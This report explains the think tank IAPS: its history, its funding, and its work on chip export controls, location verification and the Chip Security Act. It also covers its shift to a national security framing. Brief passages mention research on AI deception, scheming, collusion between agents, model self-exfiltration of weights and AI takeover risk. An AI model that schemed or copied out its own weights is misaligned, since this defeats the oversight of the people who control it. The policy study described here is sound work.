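# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: its theory of change and its national security framing

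## What IAPS is and how it began

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US think tank that tries to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, mainly through research for policymakers in Washington. It grew out of the research organisation Rethink Priorities in the second half of 2023. It focuses on AI chips, the security of AI systems, and US-China relations.

A policy think tank studies public problems and tries to get its conclusions to the people who write laws and rules. Its staff publish reports, brief officials and congressional aides, suggest changes to regulations and talk to journalists, but they have no authority to make the decisions. This makes a think tank's theory of change, its account of how its activities should bring about its goal, unusually important. A charity that hands out bed nets can protect a child from malaria in a few steps, but a think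 tank's paper has to reach a reader, influence a decision and, through that decision, change the conduct of companies or foreign governments before it lowers any risk, and each of these steps can fail. IAPS does not appear to have published a document called a theory of change, so any account of its reasoning is a reconstruction from its public statements, yearly reviews and policy papers.

Much of the institute's work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies need large amounts of computing power ("compute") to train and run these models, and it comes chiefly from specialised chips. Chips are physical goods, so a government can try to keep them from a rival. The United States does so through export controls, which ban or require a licence for the sale of listed goods to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry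 and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, which gave people who had been thinking about AI risk in rather abstract terms a policy in force to study.

### A team inside Rethink Priorities

Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis started Rethink Priorities in 2018. By its own account, it grew from the two of them to more than sixty staff. It worked on animal welfare and global health as well as AI. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and effort do the most good.

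By June 2023 its AI Governance and Strategy team had eleven members. The team aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from the development and use of AI, both through research and by strengthening the young field of AI governance, for instance by bringing new people into it. The team preferred to write short pieces quickly and to brief particular decision-makers, though it still wrote some long reports. Much of its work never became public.

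The team's preference for fast work was recent. In 2022 it had put more effort into strategic clarity, which meant working out what anyone should want from AI policy. It helped organise a conference for people working on strategy for existential risk from AI, and surveyed the field about which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. Then governments and the public grew interested in AI faster than the team had expected. Long projects went out of date before they were finished, and officials wanted more advice than the staff could supply. So the team shifted its focus somewhat from companies to governments, and somewhat towards arguing for particular proposals, though it still spent more of its effort working out which proposals were good. It also decided to think more about domestic regulation and "not just national security policy", which suggests that national security was already its usual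 way of engaging with government in 2022, well before IAPS existed.

IAPS had four workstreams, most of them only a few months old. Two researchers covered compute governance, which means steering AI through control over computing power. One of them, Erich Grunewald, was studying how far the 2022 export controls kept Chinese developers from the best chips, given that China might make its own or smuggle in large numbers of them. The other, Onni Aarne, was studying hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that could block dangerous uses or let a developer prove to outsiders what it had and had not done with its systems. Oliver Guest was the only person in the China workstream. His work included track II diplomacy, in which scholars and others without official posts talk where governments cannot easily do so.

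A third group, on lab governance, addressed the AI companies directly. Its three members wanted to publish a new recommendation every two to four weeks, on topics such as safety culture, the isolation of computer systems and the safe shutdown of a model already in use. Each recommendation would have a version that companies could adopt at once and costlier versions for when risks passed some threshold.

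The team working on US regulations planned to spend its first three months consulting for contacts in think tanks, technical organisations and government who had "the connections and mainstream credibility to influence policy directly". This implied that the team did not yet think it had enough of either. It hoped to build its own expertise and connections in Washington later.

### The launch

The IAPS team still used its old name in June 2023, and its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, described work planned for 2024, which puts the launch in the second half of 2023. The statement gave the mission as "reducing risks related to the development & deployment of advanced AI". A launch notice with the same title from Rethink Priorities, the parent organisation, used "frontier AI systems" instead of "advanced AI", with no evident difference in meaning. Neither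 text mentioned national security or American competitiveness.

IAPS planned to use nearly the same methods as the old team. It would do research that tied concrete recommendations to strategic considerations, and strengthen coordination and recruitment across the field. It promised both deep research on its own agenda and quick answers to decision-makers' immediate questions, and it would keep some of the work private. It called itself nonpartisan, and its staff were then spread across San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford.

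Three teams replaced the four workstreams. The AI regulation team asked how the United States should set up and run an agency to regulate advanced AI, and how regulators could update their rules quickly but carefully. It did this partly by studying how other industries had handled the same problems. The compute governance team asked what effects the existing export controls were having, and which changes to the controls or their enforcement would be feasible and beneficial. The international governance and China team had the widest remit, covering possible international regimes for frontier AI, relations between China and the West, and technical and political developments inside China.

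Lab governance was no longer a separate team. IAPS said it also worked outside "the above four areas" just after listing three, so the phrase looks like a leftover from an earlier draft with four teams. The compute and China programmes remained almost unchanged through the launch. IAPS researchers were already working on chips and China in mid-2023, and gave catastrophic risk as their reason, so IAPS did not take up the subject to please a later administration.

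The regulation team seems to have changed its name fairly soon. Open Philanthropy (2024), the institute's largest known funder, described the field of study as "AI policy and standards". *Our People*, a staff page of the Social Market Foundation, the British think tank where the IAPS researcher Bill Anderson-Samways used to work, places him on a "Policy & Standards team". If this was the same team, it dropped "regulation" from its name before Washington turned against regulating AI.

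### New leaders from national security

In October 2024 IAPS hired Jenny Marron as Director of Policy and Engagement. Marron had worked at the White House National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and had held several posts in the State Department from 2010 to 2019. According to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron as Director*, she led State Department teams that worked on reducing violence, stabilising conflicts and using data to watch for instability abroad. Her career, then, had been in foreign policy rather than AI. In the same announcement Wildeford, by then the institute's Chief Advisory Executive, said that IAPS sought to promote "safety, security, innovation, and American competitiveness".

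Marron arrived before the presidential election of November 2024, so IAPS cannot have hired her in response to the result. It may have been preparing for either outcome, and a think tank that wants meetings with officials has good reason to employ a former official under any president. Hiring her was also the obvious way to fix its weakness in 2023, when the team had to rely on other people's credibility.

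A year later, in October 2025, Marron became Executive Director. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive* also announced several other appointments. Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer, responsible for long-term vision and research priorities. Amanda El-Dakhakhni took over the compute policy team, which was to spend more time with policymakers. Zoe Williams, one of the three people working on lab governance in 2023, became Managing Director, and Renan Araujo became Director of Programs, responsible for recruitment, events and field-building. IAPS (2025) reported ten new staff for the year, nearly as many as the whole team had in mid-2023, and a class of 29 policy fellows.

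In 2026 Leigh Nolan joined as Policy Director after fourteen years of national security work in the US government. She had served on the White House National Security Staff and in the Departments of State and Defense, according to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*. Her last government posts concerned homeland defence and keeping the Defense Department running in an emergency. Marron described the institute's mission at the time as making sure that policymakers respond to "the high-stakes implications of advanced AI", which covers the launch mission and much more. Two of the most senior people at IAPS had now worked for the National Security Council or its staff. They know how such offices use advice and which kinds of argument they take seriously. That experience helps explain the language of the institute's papers, but it is weaker evidence of what its researchers worry about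 most.

Wildeford left IAPS, probably in the first months of 2026, and is now head of policy at the AI Policy Network. IAPS still called him its Chief Strategy Officer at the end of 2025, and he is missing from a list of its leaders that the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, dates to March 2026, though that list may be incomplete. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the network builds bipartisan support for policies that "prepare America for AI superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI Policy Institute, whose director Daniel Colson founded both organisations, calls the network "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". Wildeford thus moved from an institute that mainly researches and advises to an organisation that campaigns. IAPS was still legally part of the charity Rethink Priorities, and US tax law limits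 how much lobbying such a charity can do.

### Separation and money

Rethink Priorities is the fiscal sponsor of IAPS. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lends its legal status and administration to a project that is not a legal entity. Donors give to the charity, which passes the money to the project and is responsible for how the project spends it. According to IAPS, Rethink Priorities' operations department handles the institute's administration, and the institute is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board.

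IAPS and Rethink Priorities decided to separate because each thought it could achieve more alone. One of several reasons was that they needed different kinds of operational support. IAPS had come to focus mainly on Washington policy, while Rethink Priorities still compares causes as far apart as shrimp welfare and reproductive health. Size may also have played a part. In April 2025 IAPS won a single grant worth about $5.75 million a year, almost exactly what Rethink Priorities expected to spend in 2025 on all its own research departments and core operations. Rethink Priorities has since begun building a new AI strategy team to work on AI questions outside Washington policymaking.

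Rethink Priorities expected IAPS to become a fully separate entity in 2026, but that had not happened by mid-May, when IAPS published *After Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026), a set of proposals to the White House on AI and national security. At that time, its website still described the institute as a project fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities. It is unclear whether the two have separated since.

Nearly all of IAPS's publicly recorded funding comes from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which recommends grants on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its first grant to IAPS, in January 2024, was $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs. It added $828,049 that April for the same purposes. A much larger grant followed a year later. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records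 $11,510,081 over two years for general support, which the institute can spend as it chooses. All three grants belong to the funder's programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and American competitiveness is not among their stated purposes.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, is a much smaller donor than Open Philanthropy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $572,000 from him for IAPS, with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. Of this, $300,000 is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only to the extent that other donors also give. The three Open Philanthropy grants make up about 96 per cent of the total for these grants and Tallinn's $572,000 combined. Other gifts would lower that share, but it is hard to say by how much.

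IAPS has called intellectual independence a core value since its launch, when it said that it takes no money from for-profit organisations. This rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, since the institute makes proposals that would cost chip-makers and AI companies money. It doesn't prevent dependence on a single foundation, and the institute would be in serious trouble if one philanthropic funder lost interest in its approach.

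The rest of the policy exists in two versions. In one, IAPS says its money comes "solely" from non-profit philanthropic organisations and individual donors. This version is probably the older, because its wording is close to that of the launch statement. The other lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, individual donors and "allied governments". It is most likely the current version, since the Longterm Wiki recorded it for 2025 and an AI model checked it on 30 April 2026 and found it still accurate. The difference matters because a government that pays for research on export controls or relations with China may have its own interest in what the research recommends.

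## How research is supposed to reduce risk

The public statements and papers of IAPS imply five premises about how its research leads to less risk:

1. Advanced AI poses severe risks, and policy can lower them.
2. US federal decisions matter more than anyone else's.
3. Officials lack technical knowledge, and they will use it if it arrives in time and in a usable form.
4. Agencies and companies carry out the policies that officials adopt.
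5. Trained people multiply the effect of the research.

Leaving training aside, a proposal has no effect unless the other four conditions all hold. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance, all four would hold about a quarter of the time. A proposal can still be a good bet if the harm it aims to prevent is large enough, but most of the institute's proposals can probably be expected to fail.

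### Evidence for the premises

Michael Aird, who co-led the Rethink Priorities team from which IAPS grew, made the case that AI is dangerous in *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He argued that AI as capable as the best scientists is possible, that several well-funded companies are trying to build it, and that one of them will probably succeed. His best guess was a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2040, though he said he would not be shocked if it took five years or 120. It is harder to show that policy can lower the risk. A measure that slows a rival state may make that state less likely to build something dangerous but also make a war over AI more likely, and nobody can say with much confidence which effect is larger.

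Washington matters a great deal, at least for chips. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. But the factories are in other countries, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so American rules depend on the cooperation of foreign firms and governments. An institute that concentrates on Washington is also vulnerable when an administration has different goals.

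The evidence that officials want technical help comes mostly from people who offer it. The hosts of the Aird interview said that decision-makers at key institutions were asking for the team's work on compute, but they said it while advertising a job there. Aird gave better evidence of how little help was available when he said his team was compiling a database of policies against AI risk that the US government might adopt within five to ten years, because nobody had yet listed them all in one place. If IAPS is right, the gap hasn't closed since. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports that its researchers found shortages of AI security staff across the federal government.

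Still, officials often understand an issue well enough but want a different outcome. A senator who sides with a chip company may understand its chips well. In that case, research mostly helps the officials who already agree with it, which may be enough to change the outcome if the two sides are evenly matched.

Enforcement looks like the weakest point. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes for smuggling AI chips, so the controls have some effect, but Tavenner reports that Feldgoise thinks the existing system is struggling to enforce them. A think tank can recommend more inspectors, but Congress has to fund them.

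As for training, IAPS chose its 29 policy fellows for 2025 from more than 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. It did not report in its review where any fellows had gone to work. The number of applicants shows that many people want to enter the field, but not that the fellowship changes what they do there. People who can pass such a selection would often have found good policy jobs anyway, so the fellowship should get credit only for the difference it makes. Comparing fellows' later jobs with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place would give decent evidence of that difference.

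### Choosing what to aim for

A theory of change describes how an organisation gets results, but not which results are worth having. Two people could agree on how to brief a congressional aide but disagree about whether the aide should try to widen the American lead over China. IAPS researchers use the term "strategic vision" for a high-level view of how to get safely through the transition to powerful AI.

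The field has been short of such views for years, which is why Rethink Priorities ran its 2022 survey on intermediate goals. These goals are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, a cheaper malaria vaccine would be one. Rethink Priorities asked 229 people to take the survey, and 107 responded.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a 2026 report by Delaney, Kostylew, Oliver Guest and Peter Wildeford, starts from three severe risks: that powerful AI systems with the wrong goals take over, that competition over AI leads to war, and that AI lets a small group of people concentrate power. It compares nine visions, which differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development becomes and how states relate to one another. It rates each vision from red through yellow to green for feasibility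 and for its effect on the three risks. The researchers call these ratings subjective, and the ratings are best read as their considered opinions. The report is not a statement of the institute's position.

Delaney and colleagues connect disputed facts to policy goals, which is the most useful part of their work for a policy researcher. They call the uncertainties that determine how achievable and desirable a vision is "cruxes". Examples include how fast AI will progress and how much it will transform relations between states. Someone who expects AI to let one country dominate all the others might favour a vision that preserves a balance of power, in which a bigger American lead over China looks less valuable. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in nearly all of the visions, so researchers can work on it without first settling what they think about China. The value of chip controls,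 however, depends heavily on how much one wants the United States to be ahead.

Location verification uses technical checks to establish whether an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. Its immediate use is to enforce export controls, but states could also use it to check compliance with a treaty. IAPS claims more influence for this proposal than for any of its others.

### How to locate a chip

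IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne (April 2024), compares ways to check where a chip is. It favours measuring communication delay and advises against relying on GPS, because researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment and a chip deep inside a data centre may not receive the real ones.

A server in a known place, which they call a landmark, exchanges a short message with the chip. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time taken puts an upper limit on the distance. Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message. The signal had to cover the distance twice, which leaves 5 milliseconds for each crossing. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Through optical fibre, where light travels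 only about 200 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,000 km. The formula for fibre is

D = 200 × T

where D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and T is the one-way time in milliseconds.

Brass and Aarne applied this to real timings between data centres. A signal between Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip in Tokyo must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the buyer had secretly resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China or many other places, so an inspector would have reason to ask about it, but the method can't prove smuggling.

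A smuggler can't cheat by delaying the reply, because that only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, the smuggler has to speed up the signal. A private fibre line, which avoids the detours and congestion of the ordinary internet, would fool a method calibrated to typical speeds but not one that uses the strict limit of 200 km per millisecond. A laser link through space might exceed even that limit. Inspectors could respond by using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, but then many chips that haven't been smuggled, perhaps more than half, would fail the test. The Tokyo chip would fail because at 300 km per millisecond its limit grows to about 1,400 km, and a circle of that radius around Osaka includes part of the Chinese coast.

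Stolen keys are probably a bigger problem. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A computer in a permitted country could then answer on behalf of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by the distinctive features of its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

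Brass and Aarne accepted that a determined government could get around the checks, and compared the checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses the cleverest messages. They thought a few dozen landmarks would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later, much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The later figure is still cheap for a government programme, but the first was clearly too optimistic.

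### From the paper to Congress

IAPS raised the idea with the White House on 14 March 2025, in response to the administration's request for public comments on a planned AI strategy. Its submission, *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), made two modest requests on this point: a study of whether delay-based verification was feasible, and a pilot registry of chips at BIS.

Two months later Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which went much further. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. A House version followed on 15 May. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the main requirements, according to Legis1,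 a legislative news site.

The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, also included location verification. The bill was already two months old, so the plan cannot have inspired it. But when the bill passed its House committee, supporters presented it as a way to carry out the plan, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. That was sensible politics, because the bill needed Republican votes and the president's signature.

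The bill's requirements loosened as it advanced. In August 2025 an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days, but still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, and so would statements from the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require the audits to be random, so a smuggler with enough notice could move the evidence before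 the auditors arrive. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so Congress could pass the bill without any chip ever having to respond to a landmark.

In July 2026 the bill's supporters got it and two other chip bills included in a planned amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Tech*, 2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers often use it to carry measures that might not pass on their own. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, and he gave it on 3 December. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

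### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the leading AI chip designer Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own staff seem to have been less worried. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that they had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked, so the claim rests on the recollection of one supporter of the bill. But in December 2025 Nvidia had also announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Engineers have also demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's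 H100 chips, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. This evidence makes the claim of infeasibility look doubtful, though tracking may still be untested on a very large number of chips.

A related complaint is that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. According to Transformer, James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replies that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary encryption key. If so, a software update might be enough, and IAPS has estimated that this could take as little as six months.

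Nvidia has also said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". Under the clause it quotes, however, the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, which is weaker than banning one. Nvidia's worry also has some basis, since Brass and Aarne discussed letting regulators slow down or disable chips whose location they could not verify. Foreign buyers who know this may well wonder what a later version of the law would require.

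The strongest objection is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Timing a signal would give the same result in both cases. Location verification addresses physical smuggling but does little about Chinese developers who use chips that legally stay abroad.

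In October 2026, CSET's researchers took a favourable but guarded view of the delay method. They assessed five kinds of check, from inspections by post to satellite positioning, and found only physical inspections and the delay method verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. He added that the delay method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

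### Who deserves the credit

IAPS says that the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on location verification and that the AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations on the same subject. The dates are consistent with this, since Brass and Aarne published a detailed technical proposal thirteen months before Cotton introduced the bill, and IAPS made its submission four months before the plan came out. When an industry calls a measure infeasible, lawmakers need technical arguments from someone the industry doesn't pay, and IAPS could supply them.

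But others proposed location verification too. Aarne and two other researchers had already discussed it in a January 2024 report on governable chips for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. Brass and Aarne built on academic work about locating data in the cloud, and took the idea of a chip registry from earlier papers on AI governance. CNAS (2025) recommended software-based location checks a month after the bill appeared. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also proposed the delay method, and a fellow at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, argued for location checks in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. With so many people making similar proposals, a congressional aide may not remember where the idea came from.

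A criminal case also helped the bill. The House committee approved it a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) credited the case with giving the effort new urgency. The bill required more than IAPS had asked of the White House, so the institute's submission cannot have been its template. Most likely, IAPS was one of several groups that made the idea look respectable and workable before Congress wanted it. Only the aides who drafted the bill could say whether Congress would have reached the same point without IAPS, and their account would be better evidence than the institute's own.

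In its March 2025 submission, IAPS proposed that BIS reward people who report export violations, using money from penalties on violators. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act 27 days later, on 10 April. The bill would create such rewards and protect whistleblowers, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). IAPS claims that this bill, too, incorporated its research. If IAPS did shape the bill, it probably did so through earlier papers or conversations, because 27 days is very little time to turn a proposal in a public comment into a bipartisan bill.

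The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026) reported, and it then went to the House. The bill advanced more easily than location verification, perhaps because it requires nothing of chip designers and needs no new technology. The program still needs enough BIS investigators to follow up on the tips.

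## National security and competitiveness as reasons for AI policy

IAPS proposed location checks and whistleblower rewards to the White House under the heading of denying technology to foreign adversaries. Someone worried only about humans losing control of AI could also have supported the location checks, because they might be useful in a treaty. An institute's public reason for a policy can therefore differ from its staff's own reasons, but over time the public reason affects which policies the institute proposes and which officials it works with.

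A national security framing justifies an AI policy as protecting a state against adversaries, attacks or severe disruption, while a competitiveness framing justifies it as keeping US technology and industry ahead of rivals. The two often support the same policy, but they can conflict. For example, chip sales to China help competitiveness by earning American companies money they can spend on better chips, but the buyer may use the chips to build weapons.

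Arguments from public safety, such as those in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), do not depend on there being an enemy, because people need protection from a dangerous model whether a spy steals it, a criminal misuses it or its developer makes a mistake. Arguments from catastrophic risk concern only the largest disasters, and in them foreigners' lives usually matter as much as Americans'.

### The submission of March 2025

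IAPS set out its whole case when the new administration requested comments on its AI Action Plan. In its reply, IAPS described its research as work that "enhances national competitiveness and mitigates emerging risks", whereas its 2023 mission had mentioned only the risks. It warned that Chinese developers were about six months behind the leading American ones and that America's leadership was under threat.

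The first of its three goals was trust in American AI. Governments, businesses and consumers will not adopt systems they consider insecure or unreliable, so better security should help American companies sell their systems. IAPS wanted more federal research on security and reliability. It also wanted the government to designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure and make the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping to protect it. The second goal was to deny adversaries advanced computing, mainly through export controls.

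The third goal was readiness for new capabilities. IAPS asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to extend its evaluation standards beyond cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction to cover deception by AI models, scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), collusion between AI agents, and automated AI research. People worried about loss of control want to measure these things, all of which can occur without a foreign adversary. IAPS made the request in a document that ended by referring to America's "competitive edge in the AI race".

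Some of this language was suited to the request IAPS was answering, so praise of American leadership in such a document is weak evidence of what its writers believe. The executive order behind the request called for American "global AI dominance", and *Shaping America's AI Future*, IAPS's own summary of its submission, promised a route to "the AI golden age". The Institute for Progress replied a day later and opened in similar terms, writing that a new age of scientific discovery and economic growth was within reach (IFP 2025).

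IAPS relabelled safety research as security research without changing the content much. In a footnote to its research priorities in AI "assurance and security", it cited its own earlier work, apparently including *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024). That paper reviewed safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and defined safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

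IAPS treated the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tested models and wrote guidance, in much the same way. It proposed an "AI Center of Excellence" at NIST that would improve evaluation methods, test models together with their developers, write standards, advise other agencies and work with other countries' AI institutes. The government could create the center by "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" the safety institute, as long as some central body performed these functions. The proposal was shrewd because it let an administration that disliked its predecessor's approach to AI safety keep the expertise and still claim to have started something new.

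In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it might well have done so without advice from IAPS. CAISI kept the institute's functions, but almost a year later IAPS still thought they did not cover enough of the risks that had worried its researchers from the beginning. In *After Mythos*, Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino of IAPS asked the White House to expand CAISI's testing to cover loss of control, automated AI research and the effectiveness of safeguards. CAISI also had no basis in statute, and the memo called for at least $84 million a year from Congress.

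### Language, agenda or beliefs

IAPS was publishing on security well before the change of administration, according to its own list of publications, which runs to April 2026. Two papers on chip smuggling into China predate a January 2024 report on governable chips, and a paper on adapting cybersecurity frameworks to AI is about as old. IAPS also answered a Defense Department request for information about the defence industry's use of AI, probably in 2024. It later collaborated with the Center for a New American Security on an updated set of measures against smuggling, titled *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. The subject was the same as in 2023, but the title now presented it as a national security issue.

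The institute did move away from some of its other early topics. One paper, *Catching Bugs*, examined the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, and drew lessons for licensing AI. Another was about how outside auditors and researchers could make AI developers publicly accountable. Several papers on AI safety institutes followed around the end of 2024, including one on their Chinese counterparts. The titles published after the March 2025 submission include no obvious successors to the papers on regulatory precedents or safety institutes. Many of these later papers are about unreleased models, data centre security or cyberattacks by AI agents.

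The team's label also changed. When IAPS published its report on differential access in 2025, its *Research and News* page listed 17 items under "Policy and Standards" and one under "Frontier Security". Frontier Security is now the first of three focus areas on the homepage, and Policy and Standards is no longer listed. The new label seems to date from the first half of 2025, soon after the change of administration.

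The current IAPS homepage is only partly consistent with a steady move to the right. It places the institute's work "at the intersection of AI, national security, and geopolitics", but it does not use the word "competitiveness", and it still includes AI safety institutes among the institute's international subjects. It also mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. IAPS named neither in its 2025 submission, where it wrote more cautiously of AI that could exceed human abilities in areas relevant to defence.

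The institute's language changed most and its agenda changed somewhat, but there is little sign that its researchers' beliefs changed. The 2026 report on strategic visions still began with AI takeover, war and concentrated power, and the 2025 submission included AI scheming when it would have been easy to leave out.

### A partial return to regulation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with cyber capabilities that the company judged too dangerous to release publicly. IAPS responded with *After Mythos*, a paper containing ten proposals. Most of them called for agencies to act themselves or to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily. For instance, CAISI would negotiate agreements to test models that companies use only internally, because existing agreements seemed to cover only models meant for release. The proposal closest to regulation was a federal system for accrediting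 independent auditors, whom the government could then require companies to use. Rosen and Covino also repeated a 2025 request for a council of experts who could quickly assess a sudden AI threat, which suggests that the administration had not set one up.

In early June, the White House issued an executive order that set up a classified test of cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collected the views of IAPS staff, who welcomed the order but asked for much more. Theo Bearman wanted the definition to cover biological and other weapons and automated AI research, and Joe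 O'Brien wanted it to include models that a company never intends to release. Together they called for "targeted legislation".

In 2025, IAPS wrote about avoiding unnecessary regulation. *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy*, a later memo, uses stronger language. IAPS now considers a "comprehensive set of policies" urgent to govern the most powerful systems "across their full lifecycle", though it still lists American leadership among the aims. It has also proposed a common format for the reports on internal use of AI that companies make under laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, which would help existing rules work better. IAPS has returned to a wide range of risks, but it still relies mostly on voluntary measures at the federal level.

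### Taking away the adversary

One way to test the framing is to imagine that no hostile state exists and see whether IAPS's recommendations still make sense.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model without paying to develop it. In 2025 IAPS asked NIST for security standards equivalent to the top two of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. The highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states, even when they make a theft a top priority. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino proposed a small pilot to find out whether companies could run models under such protection and what it would cost.

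Even without hostile states, companies would have to guard their model weights against criminals, but probably not at RAND's highest security level. A model might also copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control, and the 2025 submission listed research on preventing this "self-exfiltration". A strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre would hinder both spies and self-exfiltration, while checking employees for foreign ties would stop only spies. If models become as good at hacking as state agencies, the risk of self-exfiltration alone might justify the highest level.

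Securing model weights also protects a lead for less time than the language of national assets suggests. The conservative America First Policy Institute, in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same argument about theft and sabotage as IAPS, but estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the frontier in three months on average. That might be long enough for defenders to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, but it is too short to give the United States a lasting lead.

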